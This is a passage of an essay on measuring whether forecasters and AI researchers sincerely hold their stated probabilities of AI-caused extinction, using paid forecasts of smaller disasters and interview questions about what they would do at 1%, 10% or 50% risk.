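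Extinction is still partly a problem for this payment, because the researcher pays only if people survive. If a forecaster's credence in extinction by the deadline is d, and her credence in a smaller disaster without extinction is s, her best report for the smaller disaster is s / (1 − d). If Ruth puts extinction at 25% and a smaller disaster at 3%, while Tom puts them at 0% and 4%, both will report 4% for the smaller disaster. Ruth may honestly think that a superintelligent AI would strike without warning, with no smaller disasters first.

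The test is more useful if Ruth has said that smaller disasters would probably come first. Suppose she then reports 1% for such a disaster over the next five years when the researcher pays her for accuracy, but 25% for extinction over ten years when nobody pays her. Those answers are hard to reconcile. Perhaps she gives the 25% to impress people, or perhaps she has never connected the two questions. If her paid answers are as pessimistic as her public ones, a wish to impress an audience is unlikely to explain them, though she could still have learned her pessimism from her friends. Some of the institute's forecasters expected smaller disasters to bring in protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity, and people who think that can consistently give a high estimate for small disasters and a low P(doom).

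### Asking what would change at 1%, 10% and 50%

In a discussion on the newsletter of Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, one contributor recommends deciding which probabilities would change policy before trying to estimate P(doom). If a government would do the same at every probability from 10% to 90%, it needs to know only whether the risk is in that range. This matters because researchers' estimates vary so much. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that in the December 2024 survey, a quarter of them gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more. One of his readers comments that 2% and 17% call for much the same policy, because both are far too high.

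An interviewer can use the same idea to test whether an expert acts on her estimate. He first asks what she would do if the risk of catastrophe were 1%, 10% or 50%, and then asks for her own estimate, so that she has less reason to fit her answers to what she already does. Suppose she says that at 1% she would carry on as usual, at 10% she would refuse to help make models more capable, and at 50% she would resign to campaign for a pause. If she then puts the risk at 10% but spends most of her week making models more capable, she is behaving as she said she would at 1%.

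She might reply that her team would otherwise lose its influence over safety. If so, she should add that exception to her plan, and the interviewer can check next year whether she has followed the revised plan. If she has no reply, her 10% isn't guiding her work, even if she would sincerely repeat it in an anonymous survey. That would count against calling it a belief in the full sense, but it wouldn't show whether she had been sending a message or had never formed a settled view.

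She may instead say that she would do the same at 1% as at 50%. That can be sensible if the choice is only whether to keep her job, but then her conduct can't show which number she believes. The interviewer would do better to ask about a decision that depends on the size of the risk, such as how long a delay to a new model she would accept to halve the risk. If she would accept a month at 1%, a year at 10% and five years at 50%, her vote the next time the company considers a delay will be better evidence of her credence than her decision to stay.
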